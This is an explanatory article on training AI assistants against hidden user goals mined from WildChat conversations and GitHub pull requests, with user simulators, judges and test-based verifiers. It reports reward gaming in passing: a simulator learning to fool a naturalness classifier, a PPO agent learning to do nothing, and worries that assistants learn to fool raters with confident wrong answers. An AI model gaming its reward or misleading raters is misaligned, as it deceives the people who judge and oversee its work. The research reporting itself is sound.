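# Training AI assistants on goals mined from conversations and code repositories

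## What is a latent goal set, and why train an assistant on one?

AI assistants are programs, now mostly built on large language models, that carry out requests written in ordinary language. They answer questions, draft documents, and write and repair software. A request rarely specifies everything the user wants. The latent goal is what the user actually wants done, which the user knows but the assistant does not. A latent goal set is a large collection of such goals used for training. In each training episode, the developer draws one goal from the set, hides it from the assistant, and lets the assistant work with a real or simulated user who has that goal. The developer then scores the result against the goal. Developers could write all these goals by hand or have a language model invent them. They could also mine them from records of what people have already tried to do, namely recorded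 conversations and the change history of code repositories (shared stores that hold a software project's files and every past edit to them).

A programmer who asks an assistant to "make the failing test pass" probably wants the bug behind the failure fixed. A test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result. But the test may be out of date, in which case the assistant should rewrite it and leave the code alone. Or a release may be due in an hour, so any patch will do and the proper repair can wait. All three readings end with a passing test. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a task can be ill-posed even when the assistant can carry out every reading of it. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and the assistant often has no way of knowing it.

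In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of first instructions omitted requirements that later turned out to be necessary. Their running example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment, but the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through already, so an assistant that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. On 64 tasks built around gaps like this, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The drop was this large partly because the partial instruction never covered more than two of a task's five requirements. Still, the models could have found every missing requirement by looking through the project, and they mostly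 failed to do so.

The shop owner does not quite fit the definition above, because the owner did not know about the double charge either. Of the useful requirements that users added later in the 100 sessions, 52% could have come from the project itself. So part of a latent goal may depend on facts about the user's situation that the user does not know. This makes little difference in training, as long as the developer knows the whole goal and the assistant does not.

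Developers say they want assistants that can handle unstated goals. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls it increasingly important for models to go beyond their specific instructions and understand what people intend. This raises the question of how to train models to do so.

### The assistance game

The standard formal model is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal only the human knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace it to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. It has these parts:

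- A state s, which is the situation both players are in: the files of a project, say, and the conversation so far.
- An action aᴴ for the human and an action aᴿ for the assistant at each step. An action can be a message, an edit or a command.
- A goal parameter θ, which is whatever encodes what the human wants. For a coding task it could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.
- A distribution p(s₁, θ), from which the game draws the starting state and the goal.
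- A reward R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), one number per step, the same for both players.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), depends on the state and the goal. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), depends only on the history h of what has happened so far. θ does not appear in it, and most of what is interesting about the game follows from that. The two players try to maximise

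J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the expected sum of their shared rewards, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Since the assistant's score depends on a goal it cannot see, it has a reason to find out about the goal. It can ask questions, watch the human, or start with the parts of the job that would be useful under almost any goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that the human's actions both get some of the work done and signal what the work is for. The paper gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal policies over many rounds when only the human sees each round's goal.

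Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to look for a good assistant policy. The assistant acts, the developer's software computes a reward during or at the end of the episode, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. Over many episodes, the policy improves, at least as measured by the reward.

Training also requires two more components, a user and a verifier. Because real people are slow and expensive, developers mostly use a user simulator, a language model that receives the goal and plays a person who has it. They can prompt an existing model to do this or train one on real chats, which is how *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) says UserLM was made. The verifier decides whether the assistant met the goal. It can be a suite of tests, another model acting as judge, or a person.

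The more familiar way to train assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate an assistant's replies and the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that would rate highly. Raters usually compare two conversations that are identical up to the last message and pick the better ending. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, explain that an assistant graded on a single reply gives its best guess when the right answer depends on something the user hasn't said. For example, if a user asks it to plan a holiday, it writes an itinerary, whereas a decent travel agent would first find out whether the customer likes beaches. Raters could reward a good question, but they would have to recognise it as good before seeing what it led to.

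Laidlaw and colleagues also worry that an assistant rewarded for a rater's approval can earn it by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the hidden goal θ, not on anyone's opinion of the result, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the user. This is a real advantage, but it makes training depend entirely on θ being the right goal and on the verifier checking it properly.

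Hong and colleagues had already tried training over whole dialogues, using goals made up by a language model. The model generated users with hidden traits, wrote conversations in which an agent succeeded or failed with them, and then revised the ones where the "user" revealed everything at the start. RL on these synthetic conversations produced agents that did better with real people than much larger models that had only been prompted. However, such an agent learns to expect people to behave as the language model portrayed them.

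### AssistanceZero: houses as hidden goals

For years researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, at Berkeley, moved to Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Their world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types (air counts as one). The goal, θ, is a complete house. The human sees it as a transparent blueprint laid over the world, while the assistant sees only the world and what the human does. The reward is the drop in edit distance, the number of blocks someone would still have to place or break to finish the house, so a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

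This allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The training episodes used far fewer, drawn from a dataset of houses that participants in an earlier study had built when told to build any house they liked. This was already a modest mined goal set, and the researchers had adapted it to their environment by shrinking houses that were up to twice as large as would fit. They kept separate houses for training and testing, so the assistant could not score well by memorising. Both groups came from the same collection, however, so the test shows that the assistant can handle new houses similar to those it trained on.

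PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong because it can't yet predict what the house looks like, so the clearest way to improve its reward is to stop placing blocks. The PPO assistant learned to do that and built nothing. After extensive tuning, it built about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict, from the history, which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. Working with a simulated human that imitated real players, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the simulated human needed from 200 to 158.

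The researchers tried eight simulated humans, and the choice mattered a lot. Two had learned only from rewards for finishing houses. They built much faster than people do and predicted people's moves badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The best simulators imitated recorded play (18 sessions with five people) and also did some planning towards the goal. Using one of these, the team compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained the way language models usually are before RLHF. That assistant first learned to predict a builder's moves and then, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate an expert human helper.

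| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Simulated human's actions | Helpfulness, rated by people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The last column comes from a study with sixteen people. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned baseline, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. Laidlaw and colleagues note that none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the houses before. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They especially liked how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall one block too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. It also dug out a foundation after the player traced the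 outline, and continued a roof the player had started.

The study had only sixteen participants, and the ratings are uncertain by 0.3 to 0.5 either way, but the gap between 1.7 and 3.1 is well outside that range. The limited scope of the result is a bigger concern. The researchers did not compare against full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single move, such as one step to the left, was good. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether assistance games beat training on ratings. Every participant also had a complete blueprint on the screen, so the study did not cover goals that are vague or change along the way.

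The paper ends with an untested proposal for future work on language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the goals would come from a large curated dataset of plain-language descriptions of tasks that people might want to solve. One language model, perhaps trained on some real chats, would play a person with one of those tasks, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. For a coding assistant, the goals could be sets of tests. If the human can't see some of those tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the human would never notice. The proposal leaves open where the dataset would come from and how to tell whether it resembles what people want.

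### Why the goal distribution matters

This last problem does not arise in the theory. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the distribution of goals. That was reasonable in Minecraft, where the researchers chose the houses for both training and testing. Nobody has a corresponding list of goals for everyone who might use an assistant. If p is the distribution of goals among real users and q is the distribution in the mined goal set, the assistant is trained on goals drawn from q but then used for goals drawn from p.

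For example, suppose "make the failing test pass" can only mean repairing the code or updating the test. A right guess scores 1 point and a wrong guess scores 0. The assistant can also ask which one the user means. This settles the matter but loses 0.1 points for the user's trouble, so asking always scores 0.9. Guessing has a higher expected score only if the assistant is more than 90% sure.

In the mined goal set, 97% of the people who make this request want the code repaired. Guessing that they want this earns an average reward of 0.97 in training, while asking earns 0.9, so RL produces an assistant that guesses. Among real users, only 80% want a repair. The assistant still guesses, so it does the wrong thing for one user in five and earns an average of 0.8, when asking would have earned 0.9.

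The training results would not reveal this, because the assistant also scores 0.97 on any mined goals the developer holds back for testing. An error in q does harm only if it makes the assistant guess when it should ask, or ask when it should guess. Had the real share been 92%, guessing would still have been correct, even with q off by five points. If the share is 80% in the goal set but 97% in reality, the assistant asks people a question that most of them find silly, and scores 0.9 instead of 0.97.

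Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give the general rule: ask if and only if the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the value of acting now. They also account for users often being able to correct a mistake afterwards, which weakens the case for asking in the example. Suppose a user who gets the wrong thing can get the right one by correcting the assistant, at a cost of k. At the real share of 80%, guessing is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − k), or 1 − 0.2k, which beats asking whenever k is below 0.5. Guessing may therefore be fine for a few lines of code that are easy to undo, but not for the shop that has just charged its customers twice.

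An assistant can partly correct a wrong starting assumption by reading the project for clues. Suppose it notices something that is three times as likely when the test is out of date as when the code is broken. If it started out 97% confident in "repair the code", its confidence falls only to about 92%, so it still guesses. If it had started from the true 80%, its confidence would have fallen to 57%. Guessing in these cases scores 0.57 on average, while asking would have scored 0.9, so the wrong starting point does the most harm when the project contains a warning sign.

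Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyze a more extreme case, in which the human cannot correct the robot's mistake. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks, and the robot has to infer which of two shapes the person wants. At a certain point, the only sensible move for the person's shape is to place a block at the side, while for the other shape both the side and the top are sensible. Placing a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds the robot gives to the right shape. A robot that starts with 30% belief in the right shape ends up at 46% and builds the wrong one. In general, if the robot starts with more than two-thirds belief in the wrong shape, no move by the person will prevent it from building that shape. This result applies to robots that interpret people's moves as if each person were working alone. A robot that treats the moves as deliberate hints avoids the problem, at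 least in the class of games the paper studies.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as the researchers raised their reasoning effort, apparently because the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer. The researchers' method, which applies the asking rule explicitly, did better with simulated users. But it also needs a starting belief about what people want, and the researchers acknowledge that a trustworthy one may not be available.

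### From intention to verifier

A mined goal set is one way to supply that starting belief. How far q ends up from p depends on what happens between a person wanting something and an assistant being scored on it. For the programmer with the failing test, the chain runs like this:

1. Intention. The programmer wants the outdated test rewritten.
2. Request. They type "make the failing test pass" and leave out the part about the test being outdated, which they think is obvious.
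3. Record. A chat log preserves the words, or a repository preserves the change that somebody eventually accepted. Whatever the programmer said to a colleague across the desk is in neither.
4. Filter. The developer discards records that are private, broken, too vague or too hard to score.
5. Inferred goal. A language model or a fixed rule turns each surviving record into a statement of what the person wanted, and this becomes θ.
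6. Verifier. Tests, a judging model or a person decide whether the assistant met θ, and training reinforces whatever passes.

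## How are goals extracted from recorded conversations?

A chat log records what a user typed, including corrections and changes of subject, but users rarely say plainly what they want. Developers therefore have a language model read each conversation and write a sentence or two about what the user was trying to do. This description becomes the hidden goal in training. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole process on public data in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*.

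Goal extraction starts from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The research institute Ai2 built it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and April 2024 to people who agreed to have their chats collected. The service required no account and mostly attracted people who worked in or around software.

### From a million conversations to 130,000

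Naous and colleagues kept English conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had not flagged as toxic, and removed those that began with a recurring template. They also removed the conversations used to build WildBench, a benchmark they planned to use later, and set aside 4,000 conversations for testing.

| Step | Conversations left | Share of previous step | Share of the million |
|---|---|---|---|
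| WildChat | about 1,000,000 | – | 100% |
| Non-toxic | 529,428 | 53% | 53% |
| English | 284,168 | 54% | 28% |
| Templates removed | 135,901 | 48% | 14% |
| WildBench removed | 133,897 | 99% | 13% |
| Test set removed | 129,897 | 97% | 13% |

The first step probably removed a smaller share of conversations than it appears to. An earlier release of WildChat had about 650,000 conversations, and 529,428 may be the non-toxic part of that release. If so, the toxicity filter kept about 81% of the conversations it was applied to, and those outside that release never entered the pipeline.

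To remove templates, the researchers counted every run of ten words in users' opening messages and discarded conversations with a run that recurred. This removed more than half of the English conversations. Templates are common in the data, and a simulator trained on them would often reproduce them. For example, the first 26 conversations in one public release of WildChat all date from the same 25 minutes. Eight of them request an article for the same Morocco travel guide, with only the topic changing. Six open with an identical block of instructions for an automated agent, and five ask for a long comic script in nearly the same words.

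But the filter can't distinguish an automated script from a request that many people happen to phrase alike. The person writing the travel guide presumably wanted all eight articles for a real book. After this step, a goal's frequency in the set is no longer a good estimate of how often people have that goal, at least for goals that people tend to express in stock phrases. The set becomes more varied, but q (the mined distribution) may move further from p (the real one).

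Other teams filter conversations differently. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) started with 3,199,860 non-toxic conversations from the larger WildChat-4.8M and kept 199,249, or 6%. They tolerated more repetition, discarding an opening phrase only if it occurred dozens of times. They also dropped every conversation with a single user message, because they wanted to simulate longer exchanges. Their data therefore lacks conversations in which someone asked one question, got a good answer and left. To exclude one very prolific user, they removed all conversations that mentioned any of four characters from a particular video game.

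A few sources can dominate a public log. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, excluded 3,099 internet addresses from WildChat-4.8M, which removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The later months still had huge spikes of activity that didn't look like conversation, so the study used only data from before September 2024.

### Writing down what the user wanted

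Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write an intent statement for each of the 135,901 conversations left after the template filter. They told the model to write a high-level summary that begins "You are a user chatting with an assistant language model to" and leaves out specific details. The prompt includes three examples. In one, a person asks whether a certain drug causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, and then how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. The statement for that example says the user is seeking information about weight-loss strategies and the effect of certain drugs on weight.

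That is a fair summary of the whole conversation, but it may not describe what the person wanted at the start. They may have been worried about one drug and thought of dieting only after reading the answers. A simulator given this statement starts the conversation with both goals.

The prompt comes from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author that introduced the UserLM simulators. The researchers found that a simulator with no intent statement was hard to direct towards any particular task, while one with a complete statement just repeated it back, so they used a partial statement.

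For example, suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write to their landlord about the heating. The assistant produces a stern letter that mentions legal action. The tenant says this is too harsh, because they have to go on living there, and adds that an engineer thinks the boiler needs a new pump. The assistant writes a friendlier letter and, on its own initiative, offers the landlord a choice of dates for the repair. The tenant then asks for something shorter, since it's going to be a text message. A model could summarise this in several ways:

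| The user is chatting with an assistant to… | Verdict |
|---|---|
| get help with some writing | Too vague |
| get a short, friendly text telling the landlord that the boiler needs a new pump, with no legal threats and a choice of repair dates | Leaks the answer |
| write to their landlord about broken heating while staying on good terms | Usable |

With the vague statement, the simulator might ask for a poem, and a judge would have no grounds for preferring the friendly letter to the stern one. The leaky statement lets the simulator put everything into its first message. This leaves the assistant nothing to find out, so the episode trains it only to follow complete instructions. The leaky statement also presents the repair dates as the tenant's wish, although the assistant suggested them. To avoid this kind of mistake, Gul and colleagues showed their intent-writing model only the user's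 messages.

The usable statement gives the simulator a reason to object to the stern letter without specifying how to raise the subject. But it omits the pump and the fact that this was a text message. The simulator will fill in different details, and a judge with only this statement cannot mark the assistant down for forgetting the pump. The extracted statement therefore describes several possible goals, including the tenant's.

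Gul and colleagues describe each goal in two ways. They give the simulator a generic description, and they give the judge that scores the simulator a numbered list of sub-goals. A model first extracts these sub-goals in detail, then rewrites them so that somebody with only the generic description could arrive at them. For the tenant, the sub-goals might be to request a message to the landlord, adjust its tone, and supply some background. The list makes it easier to check whether the simulator has covered its task. However, the rewriting deliberately removes details like the pump, so the list doesn't recover the tenant's exact goal.

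### Training a simulator on the user's half

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to predict the user's messages from the intent statement and the conversation so far, whereas developers normally train a model to predict the assistant's replies. They also trained it to predict a special marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply. They used 343,951 WildChat conversations, which gave about a million training examples, and kept each user's conversations together so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data.

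Prompting an assistant to play the user requires no logs, but assistants are bad at it. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, gave real users' messages an average 90% likelihood of being human-written. It gave the larger UserLM's messages 80% and GPT-4o's 3%, even though GPT-4o's prompt called for short messages and occasional typos. GPT-4o also had trouble staying in character. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. As the user, GPT-4o tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM.

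UserLM tends to drift from its assigned task. The researchers had simulated users bring 65 programming and maths tasks to GPT-4o, which scored 74.6% as the assistant when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, since real users are less orderly than GPT-4o. But UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that were not in the task. These omissions and additions may therefore account for some of the 17-point drop. In training, an assistant could lose reward for missing a requirement that the simulated user never mentioned.

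Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0, which they released in October 2026, to fix this. They first trained a model on the user's side of WildChat in the same way as before. Then they improved it with RL, where the simulator itself is the one being rewarded:

r = r_quality × (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination)

- Quality is 0 if the simulator copies out its intent statement, repeats an earlier message word for word, or starts writing the assistant's lines. Otherwise it is 1.
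- Coverage is the share of the sub-goals that the simulator expressed, according to a judging model.
- Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier gives the simulator's messages more than a 50% chance of having come from a real user, and 0 if not.
- Termination is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

For example, if the simulated tenant has four sub-goals, covers them all and then stops, but writes like an assistant, it scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. If it sounds human but leaves after covering only one, it scores 0.25 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.05. To get the maximum of 2.2, it must cover all four, stop, and sound human. The sum is multiplied by a quality score, so a simulator that starts writing both sides of the conversation scores 0.

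The naturalness reward was the difficult part. When the researchers trained the classifier only once, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrain the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output, so that new tricks soon stop working. They also tried having a language model judge naturalness, but only 14% to 25% of the resulting conversations passed their naturalness test, compared with 42% when they used no naturalness reward.

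In the final comparison, a conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals and was classified as natural by at least one of three detectors. SFTUser in the table below is another simulator trained on WildChat.

| Simulator | Sub-goals covered | Passes as natural | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
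| UserLM (8B) | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser (14B) | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before RL | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator. Part of that gain came before RL, when a different starting model and a different dataset with stricter filtering raised the share of valid conversations to 27.8%. RL then raised it to 46.2%.

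The improvement in naturalness is also less clear than the table suggests. Satisfying one of the three detectors was enough to pass, and only Pangram's average score for UserLM-2.0 rose during RL, from 51% to 59%. The score from a classifier trained specifically to spot the simulator being tested fell from 25% to 9%, and the score from a classifier trained on all the simulators together fell from 51% to 36%. So RL made the simulator much better at its task, but probably easier to tell apart from a real WildChat user. It still struggles with complicated goals, and the share of its conversations that were valid dropped from 91% with one sub-goal to 13% with seven.

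### Running the assistant and scoring it

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against different simulators while holding everything else fixed. In each episode, the simulator has an intent statement, while the assistant sees only the conversation, which can run to five user messages. Two judging models then read the conversation and the intent statement, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores. This is close to the assistance game, with the intent statement as θ, but the statement is deliberately vague, and the judges' reading of it is the only check on whether the assistant met θ.

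The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations held out from WildChat, each with a checklist of about eleven things a good reply should do. The initial assistant satisfied 51.1% of the items. Training against a simple prompted simulator raised this to 53.6%, and training against the best of three prompted simulators raised it to 57.7%. The assistant trained against SFTUser, the team's simulator fitted to WildChat, reached 61.5%. Its largest gains over the assistant trained with the simple prompted simulator were in creative writing, role play and editing. The two did not differ significantly in maths or coding, where a reply depends more on solving the problem than on working out what the user would like.

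Gul and colleagues later found that SFTUser produced valid conversations only 14.1% of the time. Their test used more complicated goals than many real chats involve, so SFTUser may do better in ordinary training. Even so, it seems that a simulator can stray from its assigned goal fairly often and still be better to train against than one that stays on task but doesn't behave like a person. Gul and colleagues did not train an assistant against UserLM-2.0, so it is still unknown whether a simulator that stays on task and behaves like a person would be better still.

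### Simulated users who give their own ratings

A separate judge is expensive to run and may not share the user's view of a reply. The 2026 paper by Naous and colleagues adds what it calls latent evaluation states, so that the simulator can do the judging itself. Before writing each message after the first, the simulator produces a short private assessment of the assistant's last reply, which has five parts:

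- a thought in the first person,
- a rating from 1 to 5,
- whether the assistant followed the instruction (yes, no or partially),
- a reaction (critique, praise or neutral),
- a few words of feedback, if the reaction is not neutral.

WildChat users left no such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro generated them by reading each conversation through the user's next message and inferring what the user was thinking. This produced 238,636 states, of which 14% were critiques, 1% praise and 85% neutral.

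If a user asks for bullet points, gets a paragraph and replies "i asked for bullet points", it is easy to reconstruct what they were thinking. Another of the prompt's examples is harder. A user asks for a script that uses a tool called awk, and the assistant writes one that uses grep instead. The user replies that it works and asks how to run it every night. In the example answer, the user thinks the assistant ignored the instruction, and the rating is 3. But the user may have noticed and not minded, or may never have noticed. The log doesn't show which, and people's own reports of what they were thinking would be much better evidence.

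Naous and colleagues found that adding the states had mixed effects on simulators built on Google's Gemma 3 models in three sizes. They measured resemblance to human messages using ten statistics of the text, such as message length and vocabulary. At the middle size, resemblance rose from 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.86 with the added states, where 1 would be a perfect match. At the largest size, the states lowered it slightly. At every size, the simulators with states were also slightly less likely than plain fine-tuned ones to complain when real users had complained, apparently because writing out a thought first made them more cautious.

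The researchers also checked the ratings against 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing that real people had rated. For the smallest simulator, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At the largest size, the figures were 0.38 and 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. These modest correlations are the best evidence that the reconstructed assessments are related to what users think, since the other rating tests compare the simulator with Gemini's estimates.

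Finally, the team trained a small assistant on 100,000 further goals from WildChat-4.8M. Each episode began with the real user's first message, followed by up to two simulated user messages. The reward was the average rating over the conversation, given by either a separate judging model or the simulator itself. The last column shows the number of arithmetic operations during training, in units of 10¹⁹.

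| Simulator | Source of the rating | WildBench items satisfied | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned with states | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned with states | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.5 |

Almost all of the improvement came from using RL at all. The best assistant gained 12.7 points, and the one trained with a prompted simulator and a separate judge gained 11. The differences among the five trained assistants are small enough that retraining them might change their order. The choice of simulator mattered much more in Suh and colleagues' experiment, possibly because their simulators were larger and their conversations longer. The clearer benefit is that dropping the separate judge cut computation by more than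 half.

However, it does change what the assistant is trained to do. When the simulator supplies the rating, the reward is a simulated user's opinion, so Laidlaw and colleagues' worry about assistants that learn to fool their raters applies here too. Gemini was instructed to consider only what a person could check at a glance, such as the format or whether the reply covered every part of the request. That is probably realistic, but it means a confident, tidy and wrong answer can earn a high rating. There is no sign of this in the WildBench scores, though the assistant was a very small model and had at most three replies in which to learn to exploit the ratings.

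## How are code changes turned into goals with tests?

A code repository often holds better evidence of what somebody wanted than a chat log does. It contains the code before and after a change, and in many cases a test that only the new code passes. A developer can give an assistant the old code and a request for the change while hiding the test. Running the test on the assistant's code then checks whether the assistant succeeded, without needing a language model to judge the result.

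*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced the method that most later systems follow. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, but developers can use the same kind of task for training. The tasks come from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Anyone can open an issue there to report a bug or request a feature. To change the code, a person submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description and a discussion. If the people who run the project accept the change, they merge it into the code.

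### Following one pull request

Suppose a small Python library reads bank statements. Accountants often write negative amounts in brackets, so (250.00) means minus 250, and a user opens issue 412 to report that the library crashes on them. Another user comments that (£250.00) crashes it too. A contributor edits one file so that the library treats brackets as a minus sign, and adds two tests, one for each form, to a test file that already has eight. The pull request says "fixes #412", and the project merges it. The recipe turns this into a task as follows:

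1. Select. The pull request qualifies because the project merged it, it names an issue that it resolves, and it edits a file with "test" in its path.
2. Rewind. The researchers' software retrieves the repository as it was just before the change.
3. Write the request. It copies the title and description of issue 412, plus any comments from before the contributor's first commit (a saved set of edits). Later comments might give away the solution.
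4. Split the change. Edits to test files become the test patch. All other edits become the gold patch, the human-written solution.
5. Test the old code. The software installs the old version, adds the test patch and runs the test file. The two new tests fail and the eight older ones pass.
6. Test the new code. It applies the gold patch and runs the same file again. Now all ten pass.

The two new tests are called fail-to-pass tests, and the eight older ones are pass-to-pass tests. The researchers discard the task if any step cannot be completed, if no test goes from failing to passing, or if the first test run fails because of a missing name. For example, the contributor might have put the new code in a function called read_brackets and written tests that call it directly. Nothing in the issue would lead an assistant to choose that name, so a correct solution that used a different one would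 fail.

An assistant attempting the task sees the old code and the request. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, its score is

r = 1 if every test in F and P passes on the edited code, and 0 otherwise.

In the assistance game, θ is this set of ten tests. The assistant can fix the problem differently from the contributor and still score 1. If it handles (250.00) but forgets the pound sign, it scores 0, the same as if it had done nothing. If the comment about the pound sign arrived after the contributor's first commit, the tests would check for something the request never mentions, and the assistant couldn't ask about it because nobody plays the user in these episodes.

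Real tasks are bigger than this one. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average request is 195 words long and the average gold patch adds or removes 33 lines. Each task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. The median task also has 51 other tests to check that the rest of the software still works.

*SWE-bench* started with 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. Only 11,407 (12%) were merged, named an issue and edited tests. After running the code, the team kept 2,294, or 2.5% of the original total. According to the paper's appendix, installation and test runs typically eliminated about half of a project's candidates, so checking the test results probably removed more than half of the rest. The final 2,294 are spread unevenly across projects, with 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 11 from Flask, another such toolkit.

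When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model solved under 2% of the tasks when it had to find the relevant files through a simple search. In 2026, the coding company Poolside reported that its larger model scored 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked.

Dropping the tests lets researchers keep far more changes. Jimenez and colleagues did this for a separate training set of 19,000 changes from 37 other projects. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from 16.4 million pull requests. Of these, 38% made no changes to core source files, 25% seemed to come from automated accounts and 24% had never been merged or approved, with some overlap. About 3.05 million had none of the problems the team looked for. Removing very large changes and capping each project at 2,000 left 2 million. The team's only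 check on each example was that the recorded edits reproduced the final code exactly. A model can learn from this data by imitating the human solution, but if it solves the problem in another way, the data can't be used to check whether that solution works.

### Running the recipe on thousands of projects

Old code usually runs only with particular versions of the other software it depends on. Jimenez and colleagues worked out the right versions by hand for each release of their twelve projects. Doing this for thousands of projects would take far too long, so a large part of the engineering in the newer systems goes into automatically building environments with the right versions.

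Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, save effort by sharing environments between code changes. They assume that a project's dependencies change little within three months, so they build one environment per project for each calendar quarter and use a separate one when the shared environment fails. The whole collection needed 639 gigabytes of storage, and they estimate that building an environment for every change would have required about 31 terabytes.

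SWE-Next works from merged pull requests and doesn't require an issue. Before running anything, it rejects changes that touch more than five non-test files or more than 200 non-test lines. For each remaining pull request, it runs the same test command on the commits before and after the merge, then compares the tests that appear in both sets of results. The tests come from the change itself or from the project's history. SWE-Next keeps the change only if at least one test starts passing and none stop passing.

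The researchers tried 102,582 changes from 3,971 Python projects and kept 2,308, or 2.2%. Of the rest, most failed because the tests did no better after the merge than before it:

| Result | Share of changes tried |
|---|---|
| No improvement in the tests | 74.5% |
| Test run failed | 20.8% |
| Setup failed | 2.5% |
| Kept | 2.2% |

One of the rejected changes came from black, a program that tidies the layout of Python code. The change made black preserve a file's line endings when reformatting. SWE-Next found only one test that it could compare between the versions before and after the change, and that test did not go from failing to passing. The change may well have been useful, but it could not become a task without a test to show the difference. SWE-Next tried 294 changes from black and kept none of them.

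Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process. Poolside starts from about 236,000 commits in public repositories and takes the request, the old code and the hidden tests from each one. It keeps a task only if the gold patch passes the tests and an empty patch, which changes nothing, fails them. In the bank-statement example, if the contributor had tested only ordinary amounts like 250.00, the empty patch would have passed and Poolside would have dropped the task. Poolside also filters by the repository's popularity and code quality, and sometimes keeps only one task per repository for variety. It ends up with 30,000 to 60,000 tasks.

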